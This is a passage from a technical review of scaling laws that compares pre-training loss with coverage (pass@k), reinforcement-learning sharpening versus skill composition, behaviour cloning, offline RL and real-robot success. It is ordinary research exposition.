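Chen and colleagues connect the profile to Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, its success rate is pass@N. If Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M · ln(1/ε), Best-of-N falls short of the reference policy by at most Cov_M + ε. For model A, this guarantees a success rate of about 95% with about 600 attempts, although 300 are enough. Conversely, they prove that for any model, there is a pass-or-fail task on which Best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. This is a worst-case result, so poor coverage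 may not hurt performance on the task a developer cares about.

### What the loss guarantees

Loss and coverage are two summaries of the same quantity, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π̂(y|x). Its average is the KL divergence, the part of the loss that training can remove. Cov_N is the probability that it reaches ln N. A low average limits how often very large values can occur, which gives the bound

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / (ln N − 1), for N > e

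where π_D is the distribution that produced the training data. In the example, the KL divergence equals the loss. For model B at N = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.54 and the true value 0.5. For model A at N = 1,000, the bound is 0.78 and the true value 0. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of models, so nobody can tighten it much without assuming more.

This KL divergence is for a complete response, so it adds up over tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that model's excess loss is about 0.15 nats per token. At the same rate, a response of 1,000 tokens would have an excess of 150 nats. Guaranteeing that at most 10% remains uncovered would then require ln N to be 1,501, or about 10^652 attempts. A forecaster who relied on this bound would predict failure on every long task, including many that models solve routinely. The growth of KL divergence with length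 is nevertheless real. For one simple family of sequence models, Chen and colleagues construct cases in which, at least a quarter of the time, a learner that must choose a model from the family has a KL divergence of H/4n or more, where H is the sequence length and n is the number of training examples.

Coverage can be good even when KL divergence is infinite. Suppose the correct output is 1 in 0.1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and a model is trained on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the examples contain no 1s, in which case the best fit to the data gives 1 a probability of zero. KL divergence is then infinite, but the uncovered share is only 0.1%, because only 0.1% of outputs are 1s. A rare response that the model has missed can increase KL divergence without limit, but it adds only its own probability to the uncovered share.

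The main theorem of the paper extends this to general models. For the model that fits n training examples best, with high probability,

Cov_N ≲ (fine term) / ln N + (coarse term)

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Both terms measure how varied the family of possible models is, relative to n. To calculate them, one counts how many representative models it takes for every model in the family to be close to one of them, takes the logarithm, and divides by n. The fine term uses a strict standard of closeness. The coarse term uses a loose one that gets looser as N grows. Neither term contains the length of the response explicitly, and coverage improves as N rises. In some rich families, the counts themselves grow with length. For one such family, Chen and colleagues prove a version that depends instead on how much the tokens vary given what came before. This matters because most tokens in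 ordinary text are nearly certain and only a few are real decision points.

The proof relies on how log loss penalizes low probabilities. If a model fails to cover a large share of responses, then on a similar share of the training examples it gives the response about N times less probability than the true distribution does. Each of those examples raises the model's loss by about ln N nats relative to the true distribution. A model with many such examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so it could not be the best fit.

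Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Only one path was valid in 94% of the graphs, and in another 5% the right path followed a rule too hard to learn from the available data. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the path length, but coverage did not depend on path length.

Loss and coverage can even move in opposite directions. In another graph experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture in which 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% followed its opposite, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. Partway through training, it had learned both rules about equally well. After that, the KL divergence kept falling as the model favoured the common rule, but coverage got worse because the model was losing the rare one. The checkpoint with the lowest loss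 was therefore not the best one to continue from. They suggest choosing checkpoints by a tournament instead, in which a checkpoint loses points for each validation response that another checkpoint makes at least N times more likely.

Several assumptions separate these theorems from real training. The main theorem concerns the model that fits the data best, but developers use whatever model their optimiser reaches. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of plain gradient descent can make coverage depend on length again, and that normalising the gradients removes this dependence. They suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, a widely used optimiser, has a similar benefit. The theorem also assumes that the family of models contains the true distribution, and that prompts come from the same distribution in pre-training and post-training. Most importantly, it assumes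 that the training data contain good responses to the task. If responses in the data are correct 10% of the time, an uncovered share of ε can become an error of 10ε on the task.

The argument from Best-of-N to reinforcement learning is also incomplete. Unlike Best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so success on one prompt can help with another. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown. Researchers also can't compute the profile for real text, because that requires the true probability of each response, so they use pass@k at large k instead.

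### Sharpening old abilities or creating new ones

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, then the coverage of the pre-trained (base) model limits what the trained model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better on every benchmark with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning tests showed the same pattern.

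The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and followed it over time.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

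In terms of the earlier example, training moves the model from type A towards type B. Yue and colleagues found that training increased both the number of problems with pass rates near 100% and the number at exactly 0%. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as varied as the base model's, made up only part of the difference in problems solved.

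The evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence for a decline. After 150 steps, the models that Yue and colleagues trained with each of six algorithms still scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The later decline may partly reflect the small training set, since the model had gone through the 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450, at 128 prompts per step. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could surpass the base model.

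Another objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Their standard may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two errors cancel. The model uses 1,924 for a sum that is 2,024, and 805 for one that is 905. But guessing cannot explain the programming results, because a program must pass a set of tests.

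The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can combine old skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first trained models on individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned the combination through reinforcement learning and could use what they had learned in new settings. The advantage of this design over tests on existing models is that the experimenters know which combinations the model has already seen.

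*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tests reinforcement learning on families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model never solved in a large number of attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed abruptly until the model solved nearly every problem. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling at the base model's measured pass@k, but the starting model may still have had a small chance of solving the problems. A model with a pass rate of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing all of 128 test attempts, but a training run with 100,000 attempts would contain about ten successes.

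Part of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the line between sharpening an existing ability and learning a new one. A language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, so any learned solution can be described as a sharpened version of one the model could already produce. Sharpening individual steps can also make long solutions practical to find. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It finds the complete solution about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it finds the long solution about once in 24 attempts. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now find a solution that it would almost never have found before in any realistic number of attempts.

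Experiments on longer problems fit this account, at least when training includes some combining. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they do not measure whether the base model would have caught up with more attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number puzzle Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers, as well as expression structures that had not occurred in training, though some structures remained difficult even when they took no more steps than others.

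Training on separate skills is less reliable. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part combinations to chains of three to five parts if supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks helped with the separate skills more than training on separate skills helped with combined tasks.

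### How small differences in the starting point decide the outcome

Qu argues that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started from different states. She distinguishes *full-solution support* (how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts) from *primitive coverage* (how reliably it performs each component skill on its own). If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model already does. If the model has the skills but almost never combines them, the outcome depends on whether it ever produces a complete solution during training. If it also lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first.

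Qu's test uses two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same 150 steps of GRPO, three times each. She measured them on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts per problem. The table shows two of the models.

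| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 before → after | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 before → after | Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 before → after | Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 3.3 → 37.6% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 2.0 → 24.2% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 18.0 → 48.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 63.3 → 99.1% |
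| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 89.3 → 100% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 98.7 → 99.8% |

Qwen3 and the third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could perform both operations perfectly, but reinforcement learning worked only after they were also given a hundred examples of combinations. Where complete solutions were rare at first, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@64, whereas Yue and colleagues saw no rise in pass@64 in their mathematics models. Where complete solutions were already common, most of the gain was in pass@1, consistent with their results.

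The results favor full-solution support over primitive coverage as a predictor. Models trained on F and then on 300 combinations improved substantially, even though they still failed almost every test of G by itself. Qu acknowledges she has not shown that measuring the separate skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions. Her models are also small and her tasks artificial, and the component skills of a real mathematics or programming problem are much harder to identify.

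Whether a model had supervised training before reinforcement learning may also matter. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning could raise pass@k at high k when applied directly to models that had not finished pre-training, but tended to sharpen when it followed supervised training. Supervised training cannot be the whole explanation for sharpening, because Yue and colleagues also found it when they started their mathematics training directly from base models.

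If the sharpening view is right, forecasters should extrapolate the base model's pass@k at large k, and pre-training loss is useful only as far as it tracks pass@k. Reinforcement learning would still have plenty of room to improve pass@1. On new Omni-MATH problems, the trained models' pass@1 after 150 steps was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 for all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues used. If reinforcement learning can also combine skills, forecasts based on pass@k will be too low for long tasks, and forecasters would need to know which shorter tasks the model can learn on the way to the long ones.

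On either view, loss is a safer guide for comparing models trained on the same data mixture, where more training usually improves both loss and coverage, than for comparing models trained on different mixtures. Even then, it can miss a threshold. When Gemma and Qwen3 had learned F and G only separately, both solved none of Qu's 150 test problems before reinforcement learning, yet Gemma went on to reach 48% while Qwen3 stayed at zero. The likely reason is that Gemma could already solve a few such problems. Its training logs show that before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 21,000 attempts. The test on new problems used only 9,600 attempts, too few to reliably detect a success rate that low.

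## Training agents on recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a network on recordings of what a demonstrator saw and did. The network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. This removes two of the differences between pre-training and reinforcement learning, because the data are fixed in advance and every recorded step provides feedback. But people still judge the resulting agent by its return, and the task's designer chooses the scale of that return.

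### Loss on recorded gameplay

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on recordings of people playing Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four combat video game. The main dataset holds 8.6 years of play from about 61,000 matches. Sampled at ten frames per second, it contains 1.63 billion images, each paired with the position of the player's controls. The networks had between 2 million and 894 million parameters. The dataset was large enough to train all of them without repeating the data so often that they overfit.

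The team studied world models, which predict the next image from earlier images and actions, and cloned policies, which predict the player's next action. They also compared two ways of feeding images to the transformer, either turning each image into 256 or 540 tokens or compressing it into a single vector with a small convolutional network.

The loss followed a power law in compute plus a constant, as it does for language models. To check the law, Pearce and colleagues trained their largest world model with ten times the compute they had used for the fit. Its best model size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast, but its loss was slightly higher than predicted, perhaps because they had not fully tuned the run.

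The best split of compute between model size and data varied much more. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best number of parameters for compute C. The best amount of data grows roughly as C^(1−a). In the Chinchilla rule, a is about one half.

| Task and image input | Exponent from the best run at each budget | Exponent from a loss formula fitted to all runs |
|---|---|---|
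| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, 540 tokens per image | not available | 0.32 |
| Imitation, one vector per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Some of this variation comes from the fitting method. For imitation with one vector per image, one method implies that the model should grow faster than the data, and the other implies that the data should grow slightly faster. The contrast between the two tasks at 540 tokens is more reliable, because the same method gives 0.78 for world modelling and 0.32 for imitation. With 10^19 FLOPs, the best world model had 110 million parameters and the best imitator had 11 million.

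Pearce and colleagues attribute this contrast to the feedback each task provides. An image and its action take up 556 tokens, 16 of which describe the action. The world model therefore gets feedback on 97% of tokens and the imitator on 3%. Actions are also coarser targets than images, since a player may push the stick forward either to chase an enemy or to escape from one.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained small networks to predict characters in Shakespeare. With feedback on all 16 characters in each passage, the model-size exponent was 0.63. It fell to 0.15 when the only feedback was which of two arbitrary groups the last character belonged to. Sparse and coarse feedback can therefore shift the best use of compute towards smaller models and more data. But this feedback came from correct answers in a fixed dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model must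 find rewards for itself.

The way data is cut into tokens also affects the exponent, and not only for agents. In a small text experiment, the exponent was 0.66 with single characters as tokens and 0.44 with the longer tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. A developer sizing an agent therefore can't simply borrow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. All these exponents describe how to divide compute between model size and data, not how fast the loss falls. Pearce and colleagues also did not measure how well their imitators played.

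### From loss to score

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured both loss and return on eight Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time and can last for many thousands of steps. For each Atari game, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded about a billion steps of its play, and trained imitators with 1,000 to 5 million parameters. For NetHack, they used 55 billion steps from AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, and trained imitators with 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

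In every game, the lowest loss for a given budget fell smoothly with compute. The best return R at each budget followed a related formula,

R = 1 / (a·C^−c + b)

where a, b and c are fitted constants. As compute C grows, a·C^−c shrinks towards zero and the return rises towards a ceiling of 1/b. In the Atari games the ceiling was the expert's own score, and the imitators reached it in all games except Space Invaders. This is good evidence for *same form*, although the formula for return has a different shape from the one for loss.

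Tuyls and colleagues then forecast the results of larger NetHack training runs before starting them. The loss matched the forecast almost perfectly, and the returns were somewhat better than forecast. Their best agent scored 7,784 in the standard comparison, in which the player's character is a human monk. The best earlier agent trained only on recordings had scored 4,504. But AutoAscend averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve levels off well below that score.

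One likely reason for this low ceiling is that the imitators lacked information that AutoAscend used, which more compute can't recover. AutoAscend tracks earlier events in the game, and the imitators' loss kept falling as Tuyls and colleagues lengthened the models' memory to about 4,096 steps. Adding the player's inventory to their input, which earlier datasets had left out, lowered the loss further.

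The loss predicted the return well in these games. Using pairs of loss and return from the study, Pearce and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game they examined. They argue that earlier researchers found weaker correlations because they trained networks on small datasets, which the networks overfit. Pearce and colleagues seem to have used an earlier version of the study with a different type of network, so their figure may not apply exactly to the agents described here.

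Even when loss and return are highly correlated within one family of models, choosing a model size by loss can be a mistake. For 40 billion steps of NetHack data, the fitted laws gave an optimal size of 138 million parameters for the lowest loss but only 32 million for the highest return. This difference is quite uncertain, because the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap and a second fitting method gave nearly equal exponents. If it is real, a developer who chose the model size by loss alone would make the network about four times too large.

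Tuyls and colleagues also chose games with fairly frequent rewards so that the score would track learning. They don't expect raw scores to scale smoothly in every game.

### How mistakes compound

Like a language model in pre-training, a cloned policy gets little practice in the situations that its own mistakes create, so one mistake makes another more likely. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded the resulting loss. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, and each of T steps can earn a reward of up to 1, its return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most order εT². Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that a gap of this order can occur even in an environment with only three states.

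Suppose a robot must follow a narrow ledge and earns 1 point for every step it stays on. It has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. In one version of the task, the robot loses one point after a mistake and continues normally. In the other, it falls off and earns nothing more.

| Steps in the task | Expected points lost if it can recover | Expected points lost if it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
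| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

The probability of still being on the unforgiving ledge after t steps is 0.999^t, and adding up these probabilities gives the expected score. For a short task of T steps, the loss is about εT²/2. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the loss by 75. After that, the loss grows more slowly only because few points are left to lose.

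On the ledge, where the robot cannot recover from a mistake, the share of points it loses depends mainly on the error rate ε times the task length T. A task that is ten times longer therefore needs an error rate ten times lower. If the error rate fell with data as slowly as the data term in the refitted Chinchilla law, whose exponent is 0.366, the robot would need about 540 times the data to do equally well on the longer task. The loss could follow a smooth scaling law exactly while the robot still did poorly on long tasks.

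Foster and colleagues reply that the error rate depends on the length of the task. If the demonstrator and the imitator start from the same point, they visit the same states until they first choose different actions. If the demonstrator also always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is in control. The recordings already contain the situations in which the first mistake can happen, and whatever follows it can lower the return by at most R, the largest possible return for an episode.

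It remains to limit the chance of a first mistake. The older argument adds up the error rates of T separate steps. But cross-entropy training adds the log-probabilities of all the actions in an episode, so it fits the probabilities of whole episodes. A longer recording gives a wrong policy more opportunities to reveal itself by giving a recorded action too little probability. For a learner that picks the best-fitting policy from a finite set Π, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

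return lost ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and n is the number of recorded episodes. With 1,000 possible policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the learner loses at most 0.85% of R, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T, and the bound on lost points grows in proportion to T instead of T². The arithmetic of the ledge remains correct for a fixed ε, but a learner with the same number of longer recordings should reach a lower ε. It does receive more data in total, because each recording contains more steps.

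This result needs several conditions:

- The learner must minimise cross-entropy. Counting wrong actions, as the older analysis did, does not give the same guarantee.
- The set of policies must include the demonstrator's. NetHack fails this test if AutoAscend uses information that the imitator never sees.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, the number of possible policies grows so fast with T that the quadratic cost returns.
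- The demonstrator must be deterministic. If it acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow as T² for any learning method.

Human players and writers are not deterministic, so the most favourable version of the theorem doesn't cover them. Foster and colleagues prove a milder bound for demonstrators whose random choices make little difference to the return. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Errors can therefore compound over long tasks, but whether they do depends on the task and the data.

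### Learning from recorded rewards

Imitation training does little to make an agent better than its demonstrator. Offline reinforcement learning aims to surpass the demonstrator by using recorded rewards as well as actions. If one recording has a good first half and another has a good second half, the agent can in principle learn to combine them. Like pre-training, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, but it has a different objective, so studying it tests whether a fixed dataset is enough for smooth scaling.

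Most methods of this kind learn a Q function, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The target for each estimate is the next reward plus the learner's own estimate for the state that follows. This method, temporal-difference learning, carries information about a distant reward backwards one step at a time. But it also passes on errors, because the learner trains each estimate on another estimate that may be wrong.

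In 2022, Google researchers used offline Q-learning to train single networks on recordings of dozens of Atari games, and larger networks played better. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) points out that such work mostly scaled to more tasks rather than harder ones. The paper instead examines whether more data would let a method solve one long, difficult task.

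Park and colleagues tested agents on four simulated tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. Programs generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount. The recordings showed aimless activity, such as moving random cubes, and the agent had to learn from them how to reach any given goal. To keep everything else as easy as possible, the team gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that might require going beyond the recorded data.

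They trained four standard methods, including a form of behaviour cloning, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps. Even with the most data, none of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success often levelled off far below 100%. The same methods succeeded on versions with fewer objects, using data from the same programs, so the recordings were not the obstacle. Enlarging the networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but did not solve them. Nine further sets of experiments, varying network type, learning rate, batch size and other settings, found no general remedy.

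Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. They demonstrated the mechanism in a "combination lock", a row of states in which the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. To learn the value of the first state, ordinary Q-learning has to pass information back through every state in the row. A variant adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimate, so in a lock with 4,096 states it passes information back in 64 steps instead of 4,096. If every step added the same small error, the variant's total error would be 64 times smaller. As the lock grew longer, ordinary Q-learning's performance fell faster than the variant's.

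The same change improved scaling on the robot tasks. Park and colleagues introduced SHARSA, a method that shortens both the chain of value estimates and the sequence of decisions that the policy has to learn. It generally scaled best among the methods they tested and used the original, smaller networks. So a fixed dataset does not guarantee smooth scaling. Next-token prediction has no chain of value estimates, because every target comes directly from the data.

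Reinforcement learning on language models won't necessarily level off in the same way. Group methods such as GRPO avoid this source of error because they use the actual result of a finished attempt, though credit assignment (working out which actions led to that result) remains a problem.

### Success on real robots

Robotics is a harder test of whether loss predicts performance. Physical trials are slow, so developers would benefit greatly from a measure they can compute from recordings.

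*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to report both kinds of measure. The researchers trained models to predict people's hand movements in first-person videos, using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of video. Each model then learned five tasks, including sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe, from a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

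The prediction error on new videos fell along an almost perfect straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data D:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

D is probably in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015. Zheng and colleagues write that D is the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. Even with D in thousands, the error can't keep falling linearly with the logarithm of D, since it would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Over the data's twentyfold range, a power law through the same endpoints would differ from this line by at most about 3%, so the five points provide little evidence about which form would hold at larger scales.

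Other robotics projects report similar trends. In *IronMind* (2026), the validation loss fell steadily with the logarithm of training hours from 250 to 10,000. *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports that a law developed for repeated training on limited data closely predicted the loss on robot recordings. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success across 25 tasks rose consistently as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. More data clearly helps robots, but these results don't show whether knowing the loss helps predict a robot's success once the number of hours is known.

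In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket, and ran 930 trials with 82 trained versions. Within each kind of policy, versions with lower error on new demonstrations tended to succeed more often. But the correlation was no stronger than one would expect from the number of demonstrations alone. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better.

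Error was a misleading way to compare different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often. The one with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, because the arm never moved in 96% of its trials. The demonstrators had paused before starting, and the policy seems to have learned to stay still. A test on recorded demonstrations can't detect this failure, because the arm eventually moves in every recording. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

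Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, allow a fairer comparison because Cowling measured their errors over the same number of future steps. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In trials where the arm started, their success rates were 71% and 73%. The error therefore helped predict how well a policy carried out the task, but not whether it started. Cowling studied one task on one inexpensive arm, so his correlations may not apply to large robot models. Still, the error could mislead developers of models of any size if a type of failure never occurs in the test recordings.

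The choice of offline measure also matters. Many robot policies generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their training loss measures how well the network removes noise added to a demonstration, not how good the final action is. In Cowling's experiments, this loss on new demonstrations rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell.

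Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, found the same split with far more data. They trained models with different designs and batch sizes, mostly on 7,000 hours of robot recordings, and tested them on three real tasks with 50 trials each. Success correlated with the error of the final actions and with the training loss, but not significantly with the validation loss. Since the models shared a dataset, the amount of data can't explain the correlation, though longer training could explain part of it. Cowling, by contrast, found that a lower training loss went with less success. The results differ because his smallest datasets were the easiest to memorise.

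Allshire and colleagues also give a practical example of compounding errors. After ten extra hours of standardised demonstrations, their robot still scored only 24% at folding a cardboard box. It had learned the general sequence but could not make the small corrections the task required. They then had the robot attempt the task, with a person taking over whenever it went wrong. Two rounds of this, each producing at most an hour and a half of data, improved the folding considerably. The method, called DAgger, adds demonstrations in the situations that the robot's own mistakes create. Foster and colleagues prove that this kind of help brings no general advantage under their conditions, but they expect it to be useful in practice, where a network may be unable to represent the demonstrator exactly.

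The variety of the data can matter more than its quantity. Cowling cites Lin and colleagues, who found that how well imitation policies handled new places and objects roughly followed a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. The number of demonstrations mattered far less. A scaling law based only on hours of recording will therefore overestimate the benefit of collecting many more hours in the same room.

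Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning after imitation should check coverage as well as average success. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found the same conflict between reliability and coverage in simulated robots as in language models. As imitation training continued, pass@1 kept rising or held steady while pass@k at large k began to fall. The policies became more reliable from starting positions they could already handle but lost their occasional successes from harder ones. Two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations first became more similar and then less so, which suggests that each had begun to memorise its own set.

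Sun and colleagues then continued training from an earlier checkpoint and from the final one. The two had similar pass@1, but the earlier one had better pass@k and led to better results with several kinds of further training, including reinforcement learning. In one comparison, each policy generated new attempts, and the team retrained on the successful ones. On a task that required threading an object through a hole, the policy from the earlier checkpoint reached a pass@1 of 37.1%, against 32.1% for the other. Much earlier checkpoints were harder to rank because they started with a lower pass@1 and, on some tasks, overtook the others only when reinforcement learning ran for long enough.

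## Agents trained from scratch: performance measured in compute

An agent that learns a game from scratch starts with random weights and has no recordings to copy. Its only feedback is the score, which is a poor basis for a scaling law because a game's designer can choose almost any scoring rule. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore measures performance in compute.

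### From score to compute

In the video game StarPilot, a ship flies sideways through waves of enemies. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level, and the episode ends early if the ship is destroyed. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average a return of 5 or 10, but little more to reach 15 or 20. The return therefore rises unevenly during training, and there is no reason to expect it to follow a power law.

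Hilton and colleagues trained a family of networks of different sizes in the same way and found the least compute any of them needed to reach a given return. They call this amount the *intrinsic performance* of every policy that earns that return. Suppose a small network needs 5 × 10^13 FLOPs to average 15 points, a medium one needs 2 × 10^13 and a large one needs 4 × 10^13. Any policy that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 2 × 10^13 FLOPs, however it was produced. Replacing the average return with its square or its logarithm would not change this number, because only the order of the returns matters.

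The best results at each budget form the compute-efficient frontier. On the frontier, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so it is no discovery that it follows a power law there, with an exponent of 1. The finding concerns networks off the frontier, which are too small or too large for their budget. Hilton and colleagues found that one formula describes them well:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

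Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, and E is the number of interactions (steps the agent takes in its environment). In the Chinchilla formula, E stood for the irreducible loss. N_c, E_c, α_N and α_E are fitted constants. The formula has the same form as one of the laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, with I^(−β) in place of the loss. The first term is the penalty for a small network, and the second is for too few interactions.

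Training compute is roughly proportional to N × E, and intrinsic performance must equal compute on the frontier, so 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. In the hard version of StarPilot, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, which makes β 0.245. If a network is trained for so long that the second term becomes negligible, its intrinsic performance grows as N^(0.453/0.245), or N^1.85. Doubling the size of the network then raises its intrinsic performance by a factor of 3.6, which means that reaching its return efficiently would take 3.6 times as much compute as reaching the smaller network's return efficiently.

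Training enough networks to trace the frontier directly would have taken too much compute. Hilton and colleagues instead fitted the constants together with a conversion from return to intrinsic performance, which could be any function that never decreases. This conversion is so flexible that, with only one network size, it could match any steadily rising learning curve exactly. The fit is a real test because networks of all sizes must share the same conversion. A shared conversion fitted closely in every environment, once the researchers excluded the earliest part of training.

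This is good evidence for *same form*, but it is less useful for forecasting than a loss law. The conversion covers only returns that some network has already reached, so a forecaster can't use the law to predict what score ten times the compute would produce. The law also can't show whether reinforcement learning offers *equal gains*, because performance is defined to be proportional to compute on the frontier.

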